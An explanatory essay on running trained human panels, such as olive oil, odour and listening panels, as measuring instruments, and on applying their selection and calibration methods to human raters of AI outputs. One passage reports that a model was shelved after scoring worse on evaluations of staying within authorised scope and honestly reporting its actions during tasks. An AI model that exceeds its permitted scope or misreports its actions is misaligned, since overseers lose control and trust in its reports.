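# Trained human panels as measuring instruments for judging deception, persuasion and harm in AI outputs

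## Sensory panels and the human rating of AI outputs

A sensory panel is a group of people whom a laboratory trains to measure properties of a product by taste, smell or another sense. The members, called assessors, might report how rancid an olive oil is or how strongly a yoghurt smells of vanilla. Each property they score is called an attribute and has a definition they all share. A panel leader selects, trains and monitors the assessors but does not score alongside them.

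Companies that build AI models, chiefly the language models behind chatbots and software agents, also depend on human judgment. Raters read a model's outputs and report whether they are helpful, false, manipulative or dangerous. These ratings influence how companies train models and can affect whether they release them. The raters appear to do the same kind of job as people who sniff olive oil, and food laboratories have had decades to work out how to get dependable ratings from people.

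### The panel as an instrument

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard ISO 8586 covers the choice and training of assessors. According to the introduction to the older text, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (1993), a panel "constitutes a true 'measuring instrument'", so the results depend on who its members are. The sentence is almost unchanged in the current edition, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2023). The British food research company Campden BRI also describes its panel as an "analytical measuring instrument" on its services page, *Sensory descriptive panel*, and says it screens, trains, calibrates and continues to monitor the panel's members.

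If a panel is a measuring instrument, its scores are of little use until someone has tested the assessors, just as a scale has to be checked against a known weight. Treating the panel as an instrument also narrows the assessors' job. Under the 2023 text, they have no say in choosing the tests, presenting the samples or interpreting the results. The panel leader decides these things, as well as how much the assessors are told.

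In 1993 ISO estimated that selection for a sensory panel removes about half the recruits, and it advised starting with at least two to three times the final number. Its own example went further, recruiting 40 people and selecting 20 to end with a panel of 10. Staff closely involved with the product should not serve on the panel, because their involvement can bias them. Screening tests recruits' colour vision, taste, smell and ability to describe sensations. Those who pass learn to detect a stimulus, distinguish its levels and use a scale, then practise on the product they will judge.

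After selection, the panel leader keeps checking panel members at regular intervals against the criteria used to select them. The 2023 edition leaves the checking methods to a companion standard, ISO 11132, but keeps clauses on maintaining skills, replacing members and retraining. According to the 1993 text, one weakness of this process is that a company recruiting from its own staff may end up with the best people available rather than people who meet a fixed criterion.

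### Measuring and liking

An analytic judgment reports whether an attribute is present or how strong it is, while an affective judgment reports liking, acceptance or disapproval. A trained panel can establish that one oil is more rancid than another, but finding out whether shoppers mind requires untrained shoppers, because practice at detecting rancidity makes an assessor a poor stand-in for an ordinary customer. The classic tool for measuring affective judgments is a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely", which the Quartermaster Food and Container Institute, a US military laboratory, developed in the early 1950s, according to *ISO 8586:2023*, an explainer from the American standards body ANSI.

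Two recent studies of food designed with the help of AI illustrate the difference between analytic judgments and judgments of liking. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026), five trained assessors scored attributes from 0 to 15, returned to a reference sample between products, and recorded nothing about liking. The researchers did not keep the individual responses, so nobody can check whether one assessor scored differently from the others. In *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* (2026), 101 diners in a San Francisco restaurant rated how much they liked five AI-designed burgers and a Big Mac. The same diners also ticked words that described the texture, which is closer to an analytic task, so the kind of judgment depends on the question as well as the person.

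If two trained assessors give the same oil very different scores for rancidity, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two diners who disagree about a burger may both be right. *TasteBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models predict human taste, includes data from 627 untrained consumers who hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.077. Yet their average ranking of the products was stable, with a reliability of 0.825 between one half of the panel and the other. Individual quirks largely cancel out across hundreds of tasters, so the average is a good measurement of overall liking, but it doesn't measure anything else.

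### The vocabulary of measurement

Suppose a laboratory has two reference samples of olive oil whose rancidity it already knows. The score it treats as correct for each oil is called the assigned value. Five assessors score the oils from 0 to 10. In March, each assessor tastes each oil twice without knowing that it is the same oil, so the second tasting is a blind replicate. In June, they taste the second oil twice more, from a frozen portion that has not changed.

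| Assessor | Oil A, March (assigned value 2) | Oil B, March (assigned value 6) | Oil B, June (assigned value 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Jonas | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Mei | 0, 4 | 4, 8 | 5, 7 |
| Omar | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Ruth | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 8, 8 |

Trueness is the closeness of an average score to the assigned value. Jonas lacks it because his scores are always two points too high. Precision is the closeness of repeated scores for the same item. Mei lacks it in March because her repeat scores are four points apart, although her averages are exactly right. Omar's repeat scores are identical, but they are useless because he gives both oils the same score, which means he has no discrimination. Ruth's scores match Ines's in March but have drifted up two points by June. Recalibration corrects this drift by retraining her on reference samples until her scores are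 back within set limits.

Agreement is how similarly different people score the same items. Jonas and Ines put the oils in the same order and the same distance apart but never give the same number to the same oil, so whether they agree depends on the statistic the laboratory picks. ISO calls agreement between assessments repeatability when the conditions are the same, and reproducibility when the conditions, the assessors or the panels differ.

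Averages hide most of this. The panel's mean for oil B in March is exactly 6 because Jonas's overrating cancels Omar's underrating. In June the mean is 6.4, a small change that barely reflects how far Ruth's ratings have moved.

The table does not show validity, which is whether the scores measure the property they are meant to measure. If the more rancid oil were also more bitter, five people could score bitterness instead of rancidity and still produce faultless numbers. Raters of AI outputs can make the same mistake. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a stable preference for longer answers even where length has nothing to do with correctness.

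### How people judge AI outputs now

Much human rating happens during training. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers then adjust the model towards the kind of answer that wins. The best-known such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Choosing a preferred answer is an affective judgment, but developers want the training to make models more truthful and less harmful as well as more pleasant. A single choice therefore has to reflect both how much the rater liked an answer and whether the rater noticed that it was false.

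Raters also supply the safety labels in benchmarks, the fixed sets of test cases on which researchers compare models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita and Welty, 2026) describes the usual practice as collecting three to five ratings per item, without lasting identifiers for the raters. Without identifiers, researchers can't discover that a particular rater always scores two points too high. Three to five people are also too few to compensate for individual errors through numbers, as the consumer panel in *TasteBench* could.

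Raters' preparation varies widely. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from AI models, two raters scored the same ten responses and discussed any scores that differed by two points or more before starting the real work. Nobody graded the practice round. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, had stricter rules. Raters studied definitions of 11 risk categories and 48 finer ones, went through worked examples that included a borderline case for each category, and labelled a pilot set of 15 or 30 items. Only those who matched the reference labels at least 80% of the time could start. This resembles the entry test on reference samples used in food laboratories, but it cannot detect raters whose judgments change afterwards.

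Evaluations before release may need specialist raters. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that clinicians score a medical advice assistant's answers against a detailed rubric, because a layperson can find an answer coherent and reassuring but miss a dangerous omission.

Language models instructed to grade other models' outputs do a growing share of the scoring, and human ratings are the standard against which these automated judges are checked. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters practised on five recorded sessions, discussed their differences and then scored 209, including 57 clips that the researchers had deliberately altered. The raters did not know which clips had been altered and never saw the automated judge's scores. Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora (2026), in *PANEL*, note that the standard for language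 models is commonly crowd-sourced preference between pairs of answers, so automated judges may be validated against affective judgments.

Most of these checks measure agreement but not trueness. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the labels in which the researchers had strong confidence. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%, compared with 60% for the AI model Fable 5. However, discussion raises agreement whether the group moves towards the right answer or towards its most persuasive member. The alt-test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, has the same limitation. At least one model passed it on nine of ten datasets, but a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes would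 also pass because, as *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) points out, the test assesses alignment with the human group rather than correctness.

Evaluations of this general kind can affect whether a model is released. On 28 September 2026, it was reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes as concerning authorised scope and the reporting of actions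 taken during tasks. That comparison holds only if the scoring, by people or by machines, was equally strict both times. A change in strictness could raise a false alarm or hide a real decline.

### The nearest precedents

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a sensory panel's full routine on AI-written text, and seven searches of preprints and the wider web found none. The 2023 text of ISO's standard applies to products that people evaluate with their sense organs, so ISO did not write it for this purpose. In studies that involve both trained panels and AI, the panel is usually tasting food. The food scientist Damir Torrico instead asked ChatGPT to act as the taster of 15 brownie recipes, some with fish oil or worm meal. It gave them all between 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Science takes a shot at your afternoon pick-me-up*. ChatGPT's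 scores show poor discrimination, the same fault as Omar's in the table.

Researchers who want better human evaluation have mostly looked to fields other than sensory science. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls for borrowing from user-experience research and behavioural psychology, partly because raters tend to take fluent text as true.

Some studies have used parts of the sensory-panel routine without calling it that. In *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of an AI system that scores psychiatric symptoms, the clinical raters had to reach 0.8 on the intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely raters' scores agree, before data collection began. They then had weekly calibration sessions to prevent drift, and a senior clinician re-rated, blind, the recordings where scores differed most. This is close to how a food laboratory runs a panel, but the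 raters scored patients' interviews, for comparison with the AI system's ratings, rather than text written by an AI.

The most closely related study is an October 2026 working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), on an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August, on criteria such as interruptions, delays and coherence. One reviewer worked throughout. A second joined in May and was stricter than the first by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches, which flattened the raw scores while the agent was improving. Adjusted for this difference in severity, the agent's scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations, less than the gap between the two reviewers.

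The correction works because both reviewers scored parts of the same batches, so a steady gap between them must come from the reviewers and not from the agent. It assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. If both had grown more lenient by the same amount, the change would have looked like an improvement in the agent. Zhang and Esposito also found that customers' support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, but this supports only the direction of the trend. A food laboratory would guard against shared drift with a reference sample. The equivalent here would be to mix the same recording, with an assigned value, in with the others every month and check whether its scores had changed.

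The difficulty with AI outputs is setting the assigned value. A laboratory can let an oil go rancid under controlled conditions, but it is much less obvious how to prepare a text with a known amount of deception or persuasion, and people may disagree for good reasons about the correct score for harm. It is therefore an open question whether anyone can set defensible assigned values for these qualities. Where they can, it is also unclear whether selecting, training, checking and retraining raters as food laboratories do would make their judgments more dependable than present practice does.

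## Selecting people by test

Training teaches people to name what they smell and to use a scale consistently. But some differences in perception are biological and remain even after thorough training, according to the review *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (2021). Food laboratories therefore test candidates first and train only those who pass.

### The olive oil test

The International Olive Council's *Guide for the Selection, Training and Quality Control of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024) describes a selection test in enough detail to repeat it. The Council is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for olive oil. The test begins with an interview, in which the panel leader looks for good health, interest and free time, and turns away people who can't express themselves clearly. Age, sex and smoking no longer matter much.

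Next, the panel leader measures the faintest smell the group can detect. The leader takes an oil with one very strong attribute and repeatedly halves the concentration by adding odourless oil or paraffin. Candidates sniff pairs of glasses, one with a dilution and one without, and report whether the two differ. One pair has no smell in either glass, and anyone who reports a difference there must repeat the tests. The group's detection threshold is the concentration at which 75% of answers are correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. In the Council's example, the threshold is 0.39% rancid oil.

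For the selection test, the leader lines up 12 glasses, with the strongest on the left. Glass 10 holds the threshold concentration, and each glass is 1.5 times as concentrated as the one to its right. For rancid oil, the series runs from 14.99% in glass 1 to 0.17% in glass 12. For bitterness, which fades too quickly for this method, the Council recommends equal steps of eight percentage points.

The candidate sniffs along the row, starting with the weakest glass, and then leaves the room. The leader takes out one glass, closes the gap and puts the glass at the end of the row. The candidate comes back and has to return it to its place, comparing it with the others as often as necessary. Each candidate does this with four glasses for each of four attributes, such as fusty, winey, rancid and bitter, making 16 glasses in all. Everyone gets the same 16 glasses, but in different orders and with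 different codes, and the leader keeps the candidates apart.

An error of more than three places means immediate rejection. The leader squares and adds up the smaller errors, so one large mistake costs more than several small ones. The Council gives these two examples for a single attribute:

| Correct place | First candidate's answer | Error | Second candidate's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
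| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The first candidate is eliminated because of the third glass. The second scores 0 + 0 + 9 + 1 = 10 and continues. After all four attributes, anyone with a total above 34 fails. In another of the Council's examples, candidate A scores 10, 10, 10 and 4 and just passes with 34. Candidate B scores 12, 11, 15 and 0 and fails with 38, despite placing every glass of the bitter series correctly. The leader then fills the panel with the lowest scorers. Candidates must therefore meet a fixed standard as well as beat their rivals, which keeps a company from settling for the best of a poor group.

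The Council sets the cut-off at 34 so that a candidate who can tell where a glass belongs only to within three places, and guesses within that range, passes at most 5% of the time. For a glass from the middle of the row, this candidate's possible errors run from −3 to +3, and their squares average 4. Glasses near the ends have fewer possible places, so the squared errors average about 3. Over the 16 glasses, the expected total is about 57, and a total of 34 or less happens a little over 4% of the time. Someone who smelled nothing and guessed among all 12 places would have only about a one in 40,000 chance of meeting the three-place rule.

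The Council wants a selection test to balance its cost against the risks of rejecting able tasters who were unlucky and accepting poor ones who were lucky. The 5% limit controls only the second risk. The Council still lets people who fail join a panel if they have documents showing that they apply the tasting method reliably.

Adding up the scores for the four attributes can also hide a weakness in one of them. A candidate who misplaced the four rancid glasses by 3, 3, 3 and 2 places but made no other mistakes would score 31 and pass, despite being poor at judging rancidity. A separate pass mark for each attribute would prevent this, but four glasses are too few to set a sensible one. To keep the same guesser's chance of passing a single attribute below 5%, the limit would have to be 3, which allows no more than three errors of one place each. A laboratory that wants to certify people for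 each attribute separately needs more placements per attribute.

### Why odour laboratories reject the keenest noses

People with a very sensitive sense of smell have an advantage on an olive oil panel, but laboratories that measure industrial smells reject them. These laboratories follow the European standard EN 13725, whose current edition is *Stationary source emissions* (European Committee for Standardization, 2022). A laboratory dilutes a sample of smelly air with odourless gas until the panel has an even chance of detecting it. If that takes a 1,000-fold dilution, the odour concentration is 1,000 units per cubic metre. A panel twice as sensitive would report 2,000 units for the same air, so the result depends on who is on the panel.

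To keep the unit stable, the standard ties it to n-butanol, a strong-smelling alcohol. One unit is equivalent to 123 micrograms (µg) of n-butanol in a cubic metre of gas. Candidates sniff several series of dilutions, and each series gives one estimate of their detection threshold. The geometric mean of these estimates must fall between 62 and 246 µg/m³, according to *Recruiting, training and managing a sensory panel in odor nuisance testing* (Turek, 2021). This range, from half to double the reference value, excludes people who are unusually sensitive as well as those who are insensitive.

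Turek was describing the 2003 edition, but the range appears unchanged in the 2022 revision. Anton van Harreveld, who led the working group, does not mention a new range in his list of changes in *What is new in the revised EN13725:2021 standard?* (van Harreveld, 2021). Karabacak, Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of Odor, Volatile Organic Compounds (VOC), and Total Organic Carbon (TOC)*, followed the 2022 edition and selected people whose thresholds were between 20 and 80 parts per billion, which is the same range in other units. The revision now requires the estimates used to qualify someone to be no more than 12 months old. An expiry date makes sense because sensitivity can change. In *Key Odorants from Pig Production Based on Improved Measurements*, two of eight selected panellists became less sensitive to n-butanol during the study and ended up outside the range.

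Candidates also have to be consistent. The laboratory takes the logarithm (base 10) of each threshold estimate, calculates the standard deviation *s* and compares 10 to the power *s* with a limit of 2.3. A perfectly consistent person would score 1. *Determination of Odor Intensity of Binary Gas Mixtures Using Perceptual Models* (Szulczyński and Gębicki, 2019) gives 2.3 as a maximum. Turek writes that the figure "should not be lower than 2.3", but this must be the wrong way round. For example, a person with threshold estimates of 80, 120 and 180 scores 1.5, while a person with estimates of 30, 120 and 480 scores 4, although both have a geometric mean of 120 (a real test uses more than three estimates). A minimum of 2.3 would reject the first person, who is more consistent, and keep the second.

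In Turek's own recruitment, 54 people ranked five samples of n-butanol by strength. The pass mark was a Spearman correlation of 0.7. Like the olive oil score, this statistic depends on squared errors of position. Only 23 passed, and 12 of them met the threshold requirement after several training sessions. Ranking five samples is a weak filter on its own, because someone guessing at random would pass about 12% of the time.

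There are two arguments for excluding people with a very keen sense of smell. Turek wants panellists of average sensitivity because the panel represents the general public. *Update on the revised EN 13725:2021* (Harreveld, 2021) describes the aim as a group of human "sensors" with very similar sensitivity. A random sample of the public would be typical but vary widely in sensitivity, so the standard's range is a compromise that favours uniformity.

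Whether a panel should be acute or typical depends on the question. Finding a faint defect in an oil requires people who can detect it, but measuring the point at which people stop noticing a smell requires people with a typical sense of smell, because a keener panel would raise the figure. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to find every false statement in a chatbot's answer needs acute raters, but one who wants to estimate how many members of the public the answer would mislead needs ordinary readers, because people selected for catching errors would make the answer look less misleading than it is.

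### Specific anosmia

Some people with an otherwise normal sense of smell can't smell a particular substance. The International Olive Council notes that this condition, called specific anosmia, is not uncommon, whereas total loss of smell is rare. The nose has several hundred types of receptor, which respond to different molecules, and an inherited variant can weaken one type while leaving the others intact. *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters odour perception* (Keller et al., 2007) linked variants of one receptor gene to differences in how people perceive androstadienone, a steroid found in sweat.

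A person who can't smell rancidity may do well on every other smell and still be useless for judging rancid oil. For this reason, the Council wants laboratories to select tasters by testing them on odours similar to those they will later judge. EN 13725 instead relies mainly on one substance, n-butanol. According to *Androstadienone sensitivity is associated with attention to emotions, social interactions*, a study of older Americans, no genetic variation is known to cause an inability to smell n-butanol. This makes n-butanol a reasonable test of general smelling ability, but it can't reveal an inability to smell another specific substance.

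The evidence that n-butanol sensitivity predicts sensitivity to other smells is poor. *Odor emission measurements* (Antonsson, Cordes and colleagues, 2024) analysed the responses of 368 assessors in 21 proficiency tests, in which different laboratories measure the same samples, and found that n-butanol sensitivity did not transfer to other odorants. In *Scents in the stack*, participants' scores for n-butanol did not correlate significantly with their scores for any other substance. *Odor measurements according to EN 13725* (2014) had already found that quality criteria based on n-butanol did not transfer to other odorants. The 2022 edition of EN 13725 lets laboratories use additional reference odours, but each must have a value linked to n-butanol.

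Some German laboratories change their assessors to suit the odour they are measuring. According to *The bombshell that Mr Antonsson and his collaborators have just dropped*, a trade article about the 2024 study, this reduces the spread of results within a laboratory but increases the differences between laboratories. Each laboratory has gathered people who agree with one another but differ from the people gathered elsewhere. Agreement within a selected panel may therefore be due more to how its members were chosen than to the smell itself.

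Raters of AI outputs could have similar blind spots. A rater may be good at finding invented references but overlook a missing warning, or catch errors in arithmetic but not in medicine. A general reading test would not detect these gaps, just as an n-butanol test does not detect that someone cannot smell rancid oil.

### Listening panels

Audio engineers have already adapted this kind of selection from food to sound. They need people to judge how much a compression format or a loudspeaker degrades sound, and some listeners hear damage that others miss. In MUSHRA, a standard method described in recommendation BS.1534 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), listeners rate several versions of a recording from 0 to 100. One version is an unlabelled copy of the undamaged original. Under the ITU's rules, researchers discard the results of a listener who scores this hidden copy below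 90 on more than 15% of the items. Researchers know the right answer for the hidden copy because they know what they did to each recording.

Lorho, Le Ray and Zacharov (2010), in *eGauge*, developed a measure of listeners' expertise that the ITU later included in its report *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014). Listeners rate the same sounds more than once, and the method calculates each person's discrimination and precision, which the developers call reliability. It then shuffles the person's ratings many times and recalculates both scores to find out what chance alone would produce. The listener's actual scores have to be better than those from the shuffled ratings.

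Researchers can calculate discrimination and reliability without deciding which sound is best, so a listener can pass both checks while disagreeing with them about quality. But a listener could also pass by consistently rating the wrong thing, such as loudness. eGauge also measures agreement with the other listeners, which may reveal a listener whose ratings differ from the rest, but showing who is right still requires recordings with known damage.

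### Screening raters of AI outputs

The best-documented early screening of raters for a language model was for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and ranked several model answers by quality, and the researchers compared both sets of judgments with their own. The researchers also had candidates write answers to delicate requests, scored these answers from 1 to 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, using flexible cut-offs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

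More recent tests, including the entry tests for *SafeTutors* and *ADAPTS*, also use agreement. A short test with a percentage cut-off misclassifies many candidates. At the 80% pass mark used in *SafeTutors*, a rater who would match 70% of labels in the long run has about a 30% chance of passing a 15-item test, while one who would match 85% has about an 18% chance of failing. Doubling the length to 30 items lowers these figures only to about 16% and 15%. The mix of items also matters. If 80% of them were labelled "harmful", a candidate could pass by calling everything harmful.

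A more serious objection is that these tests may select people who share the researchers' opinions. In the olive oil test, the answer key comes from the dilutions, so glass 5 is stronger than glass 6 even if the panel leader thinks it smells weaker. In the InstructGPT screening, the key was the researchers' own judgment. A candidate who disagreed about whether a political joke was sensitive lost marks just like one who overlooked an insult. Scores from such a test don't distinguish disagreement from oversight, and when raters will judge harm, the test also affects whose views are included in the pool.

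The InstructGPT researchers also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without a screening test, which gives some evidence of how much the screening mattered. The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The screening therefore doesn't seem to have selected unusually like-minded people, and there is no sign that it made the panel more consistent. However, the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and they did not report whether the screened raters were better at catching errors, which is what an ability test should improve.

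An example from *SafeTutors* shows how to separate a candidate's ability from their opinions. A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, and the tutor replies that x is 5 and gives the full derivation. *SafeTutors* counts this reply as harmful because it removes the student's need to think. A candidate who calls it helpful may have understood the exchange but disagree about teaching. The test could instead ask whether the tutor gave the solution before the student had tried to correct the mistake. Candidates who disagree about the harm could still answer yes, so researchers could select raters on this question without requiring them to share a view of teaching.

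Selecting raters by test works only if they can find the attribute in the text. When the judgment is about values, agreeing with the answer key means agreeing with someone's values, even if the key is called a "gold standard".

### A ranking test for text

A test built like the olive oil test could start with false statements, because a researcher can add a known number of them. The researcher writes several passages, each with 40 statements, some of them false, that candidates can check against a source document. If each passage has about 1.5 times as many errors as the next, the series could run 24, 16, 11, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Because errors come in whole numbers, the series has only nine useful steps, compared with 12 in the olive oil test.

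Candidates would read the passages in order and learn how the series progresses. The researcher would then give them a new passage with, say, five errors and ask where it belongs. Asking them to put back a passage removed from the series would be too easy because they would recognise the text, whereas one glass of oil looks much like another. The candidate's error would be the number of places by which the answer was wrong. The researcher could square and add these errors, as the Council does, but the rejection rule and the cut-off would have to be recalculated for nine places.

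The passages should vary in polish independently of their accuracy, so that candidates who judge by style misplace them. Errors within a series should be similar in type and difficulty, because a passage with one dangerous error may reasonably seem worse than one with three trivial ones. Candidates should be instructed to judge the number of false statements and ignore their seriousness. Invented references, contradictions of the source and missing warnings would each need their own series and pass mark, with enough placements to make the pass mark meaningful.

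All this would take much longer than sniffing glasses. With nine passages of perhaps 600 words each, the candidate would have to read 5,400 words before checking anything or placing any new passages. A company might use shorter passages for a first round and give the full test only to those who do well.

Before relying on the scores, the researcher would have to retest the same people with new passages. If different people scored highest, there would be no stable ability to select for, which is a real possibility for some tasks, such as detecting lies. The researcher would also have to check whether candidates' scores predict their later success at finding errors that models made on their own. Planted errors are easy to prepare in exact amounts, as n-butanol is for smell tests, but they may be just as poor a guide to how well people detect anything else.

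## Training people on defined attributes and reference samples

A candidate who passes a selection test can tell stronger smells from weaker ones, but doesn't yet know what the panel means by "fusty" or how fusty an oil has to be to score 4. In training, assessors learn a shared vocabulary and then compare their scores with assigned values until the two are close enough.

### Building a vocabulary

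A new panel usually starts by tasting a wide range of products and listing words for what it notices. With the panel leader's help, the group merges words that mean the same thing and drops those that express liking, such as "pleasant". Each remaining attribute gets a written definition and a reference sample that demonstrates it, and the sample is given a place on the scale.

Many foods already have a vocabulary that a panel can adopt or adapt. In *A Comparison of Two Sensory Panels Trained with Different Feedback Calibration Range*, Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues (2019) gave their assessors 11 ready-made attributes for pilsner beer, including malty flavour, sulphury flavour and body. They used reference beers to show the assessors the weakest and strongest intensities they would meet.

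The reference sample is necessary because two people can read the same definition of "malty" and imagine different flavours. For bitterness, the International Olive Council suggests a solution of quinine or caffeic acid at a fixed concentration, so everyone tastes the same thing.

The Council also gives beginners a rule for using its scale, a 10-centimetre line. If they have to bring their nose to the edge of the glass, or inside it, to notice an attribute, they must mark it at 3.5 or lower. This ties part of the scale to something every beginner can do in the same way. The Council recommends the rule only for early training and doesn't accept it as a replacement for reference samples.

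In *Feedback Calibration*, Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve (2018) set out three steps for judging an attribute: identify it, rank samples by its intensity, then score it. If a trainee mistakes fustiness for rancidity, telling them that a rancidity score was two points too low will only lead them to give fusty oils higher rancidity scores.

### Where assigned values come from

The most reliable assigned values come from a sample's composition. A laboratory can buy n-butanol at a certified concentration or mix a known amount of rancid oil into odourless oil. Staff then know which sample is stronger, and by how much, without anyone smelling them.

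A sample's composition alone doesn't determine its score. People have to agree that oil with 5% rancid oil in it should score 3 rather than 4. Once they have, the laboratory can make the same sample again next year and check whether the panel still gives it a 3.

Most olive oils contain a mixture of flavours that nobody can reproduce from a recipe. For training, the Council therefore recommends samples from proficiency tests, in which many laboratories score the same oil. If a trainer has none, the Council allows oils that other panels have characterised, preferably accredited or Council-recognised panels. In both cases, each oil's assigned value is a consensus of trained tasters.

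A consensus value is weaker because it contains any error that the panels share. If they all underrate slight mustiness in an oil, the assigned value will be too low. A trainee who scores the mustiness correctly will then appear to overrate it, and training will teach them to underrate it too. Adding more panels of the same kind makes the average more stable but doesn't correct the shared error.

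Researchers studying AI outputs can sometimes set a sample's reference value without relying on expert consensus. They can edit a text in a known way, use statements that the speaker knew to be false, or measure how far a text changes readers' attitudes. When they ask experts for the right score instead, the reference value depends on consensus, as it does in training olive oil tasters.

### The olive oil course

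The Council recommends about 40 hours of training for a new taster, though the time needed depends on experience. Elgaard and colleagues mention reports of 130 hours or more for descriptive panels, which score a product on many attributes. The olive oil course includes theory, such as how defects arise and what errors tasters make, but its core is repeated scoring. A completely new panel needs an outside trainer.

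In each session, trainees first score the oils alone. They then discuss the attributes and intensities with the panel leader and compare their scores with the assigned values. They can also see their statistical results, so each person knows which attributes to work on.

The main measure of trueness in training is the z-score:

z = (trainee's score − assigned value) / s

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the laboratories' scores for that oil. For an oil characterised by other panels, the trainer uses 0.7, the standard deviation of the method. A trainee who gives such an oil 5.4 when its assigned value is 4.0 has a z-score of 2. The trainer averages the trainee's z-scores for all the session's reference samples. An average beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and an average beyond 3 means training must continue.

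These limits are fairly generous. With *s* at 0.7, a trainee's scores on a 10-point scale can average 2.1 points too high before the average z-score reaches the limit of 3. The average can also hide large errors, because a trainee who scores one oil three points too high and another three points too low has an average z-score of zero. The z-score for a single sample or a comparison of repeated scores could reveal these errors. Both are on the Council's list of recommended statistics, but the Council lets the trainer choose which ones to use.

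The Council also proposes that, to finish the course, every taster and the panel as a whole should be within the limits for the chosen statistics in the last two sessions. One possible limit for the panel is a robust standard deviation that averages no more than 20% of the median score. It also recommends a final examination in which tasters classify random oils by commercial category.

Requiring two good sessions makes it less likely that a trainee passes by luck. The final examination tests whether the trainee can use the scores to make a decision about an oil.

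### Feedback after every glass

In ordinary debriefing, trainees discuss samples after tasting several, when the first may already be hard to remember. In the feedback calibration method, a computer shows the correct range on the scale as soon as a trainee scores a sample. *Feedback calibration* (Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve, 2007) compared the two methods.

An experienced panel first scored 20 commercial red wines to set the targets. The researchers then recruited 16 people with no panel experience, gave each of them ten two-hour sessions of basic training, and randomly split them into two panels of eight. One panel received immediate feedback on a screen, while the other had a debriefing at the end of each session. Both panels worked with the same wines and attributes over three weeks.

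*Monitoring calibration of descriptive sensory panels using distance from target measurements* (Castura, Findlay and Lesschaeve, 2005) gives detailed results for the 31 attributes, which the panels scored from 0 to 100. Distance from target is the absolute difference between a score and the experienced panel's average, so opposite errors don't cancel as they can in an average z-score.

| Panel | Mean distance, first feedback session | Mean distance, tenth feedback session | Scores within the target range, tenth session |
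|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 19.9 | 8.3 | 60% |
| Debriefing after the session | 18.9 | 8.3 | 60% |

Both panels more than halved their errors, and neither method worked better than the other. Members still differed widely at the end, from 90% of scores within range for the best to 40% for the weakest. A panel leader who looked only at the overall figure would have missed the people who needed more training.

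The same records can also show what each person needs to practise. After the sixth session, the panel with immediate feedback was doing badly on pungent flavour. One member accounted for almost half of the total error, adjusted for the width of the target range, because they were using a different part of the scale from the others. The leader could correct this without retraining everyone.

Castura and colleagues warn that trainees' scores can get closer to the targets without the trainees getting better at tasting. If most of the targets for an attribute lie between 20 and 30, trainees can improve quickly by learning to mark everything at about 25. The panel leader should also check that trainees give different scores to wines that differ.

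The researchers set the width of the target range using a statistical margin that grows when the experienced tasters' scores vary more. Beginners can therefore land within the range more easily on attributes that the experienced tasters found difficult.

The study had no group that practised without feedback, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback. Elgaard and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people became better at telling wines apart over 20 sessions, whether or not anyone told them the right answers. They also cite a study of visual judgment in which people given no feedback or incorrect feedback generally did not improve. Practice alone may therefore be enough for some tasks but not others.

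*Feedback Calibration* concludes that the method can cut training time significantly, but its two red wine panels learned at similar rates. *Use of feedback calibration to reduce the training time for wine panels* (Findlay, Castura and colleagues, 2006) gives better evidence of faster training. One panel could distinguish wines on a full range of attributes after nine formal sessions, or 22.5 hours, a 49% reduction in training time by the study's count. Its average scores fell within the target ranges in 69% of cases, compared with 59% for the other panel. Findlay and Castura worked at Compusense, which sells software for sensory panels.

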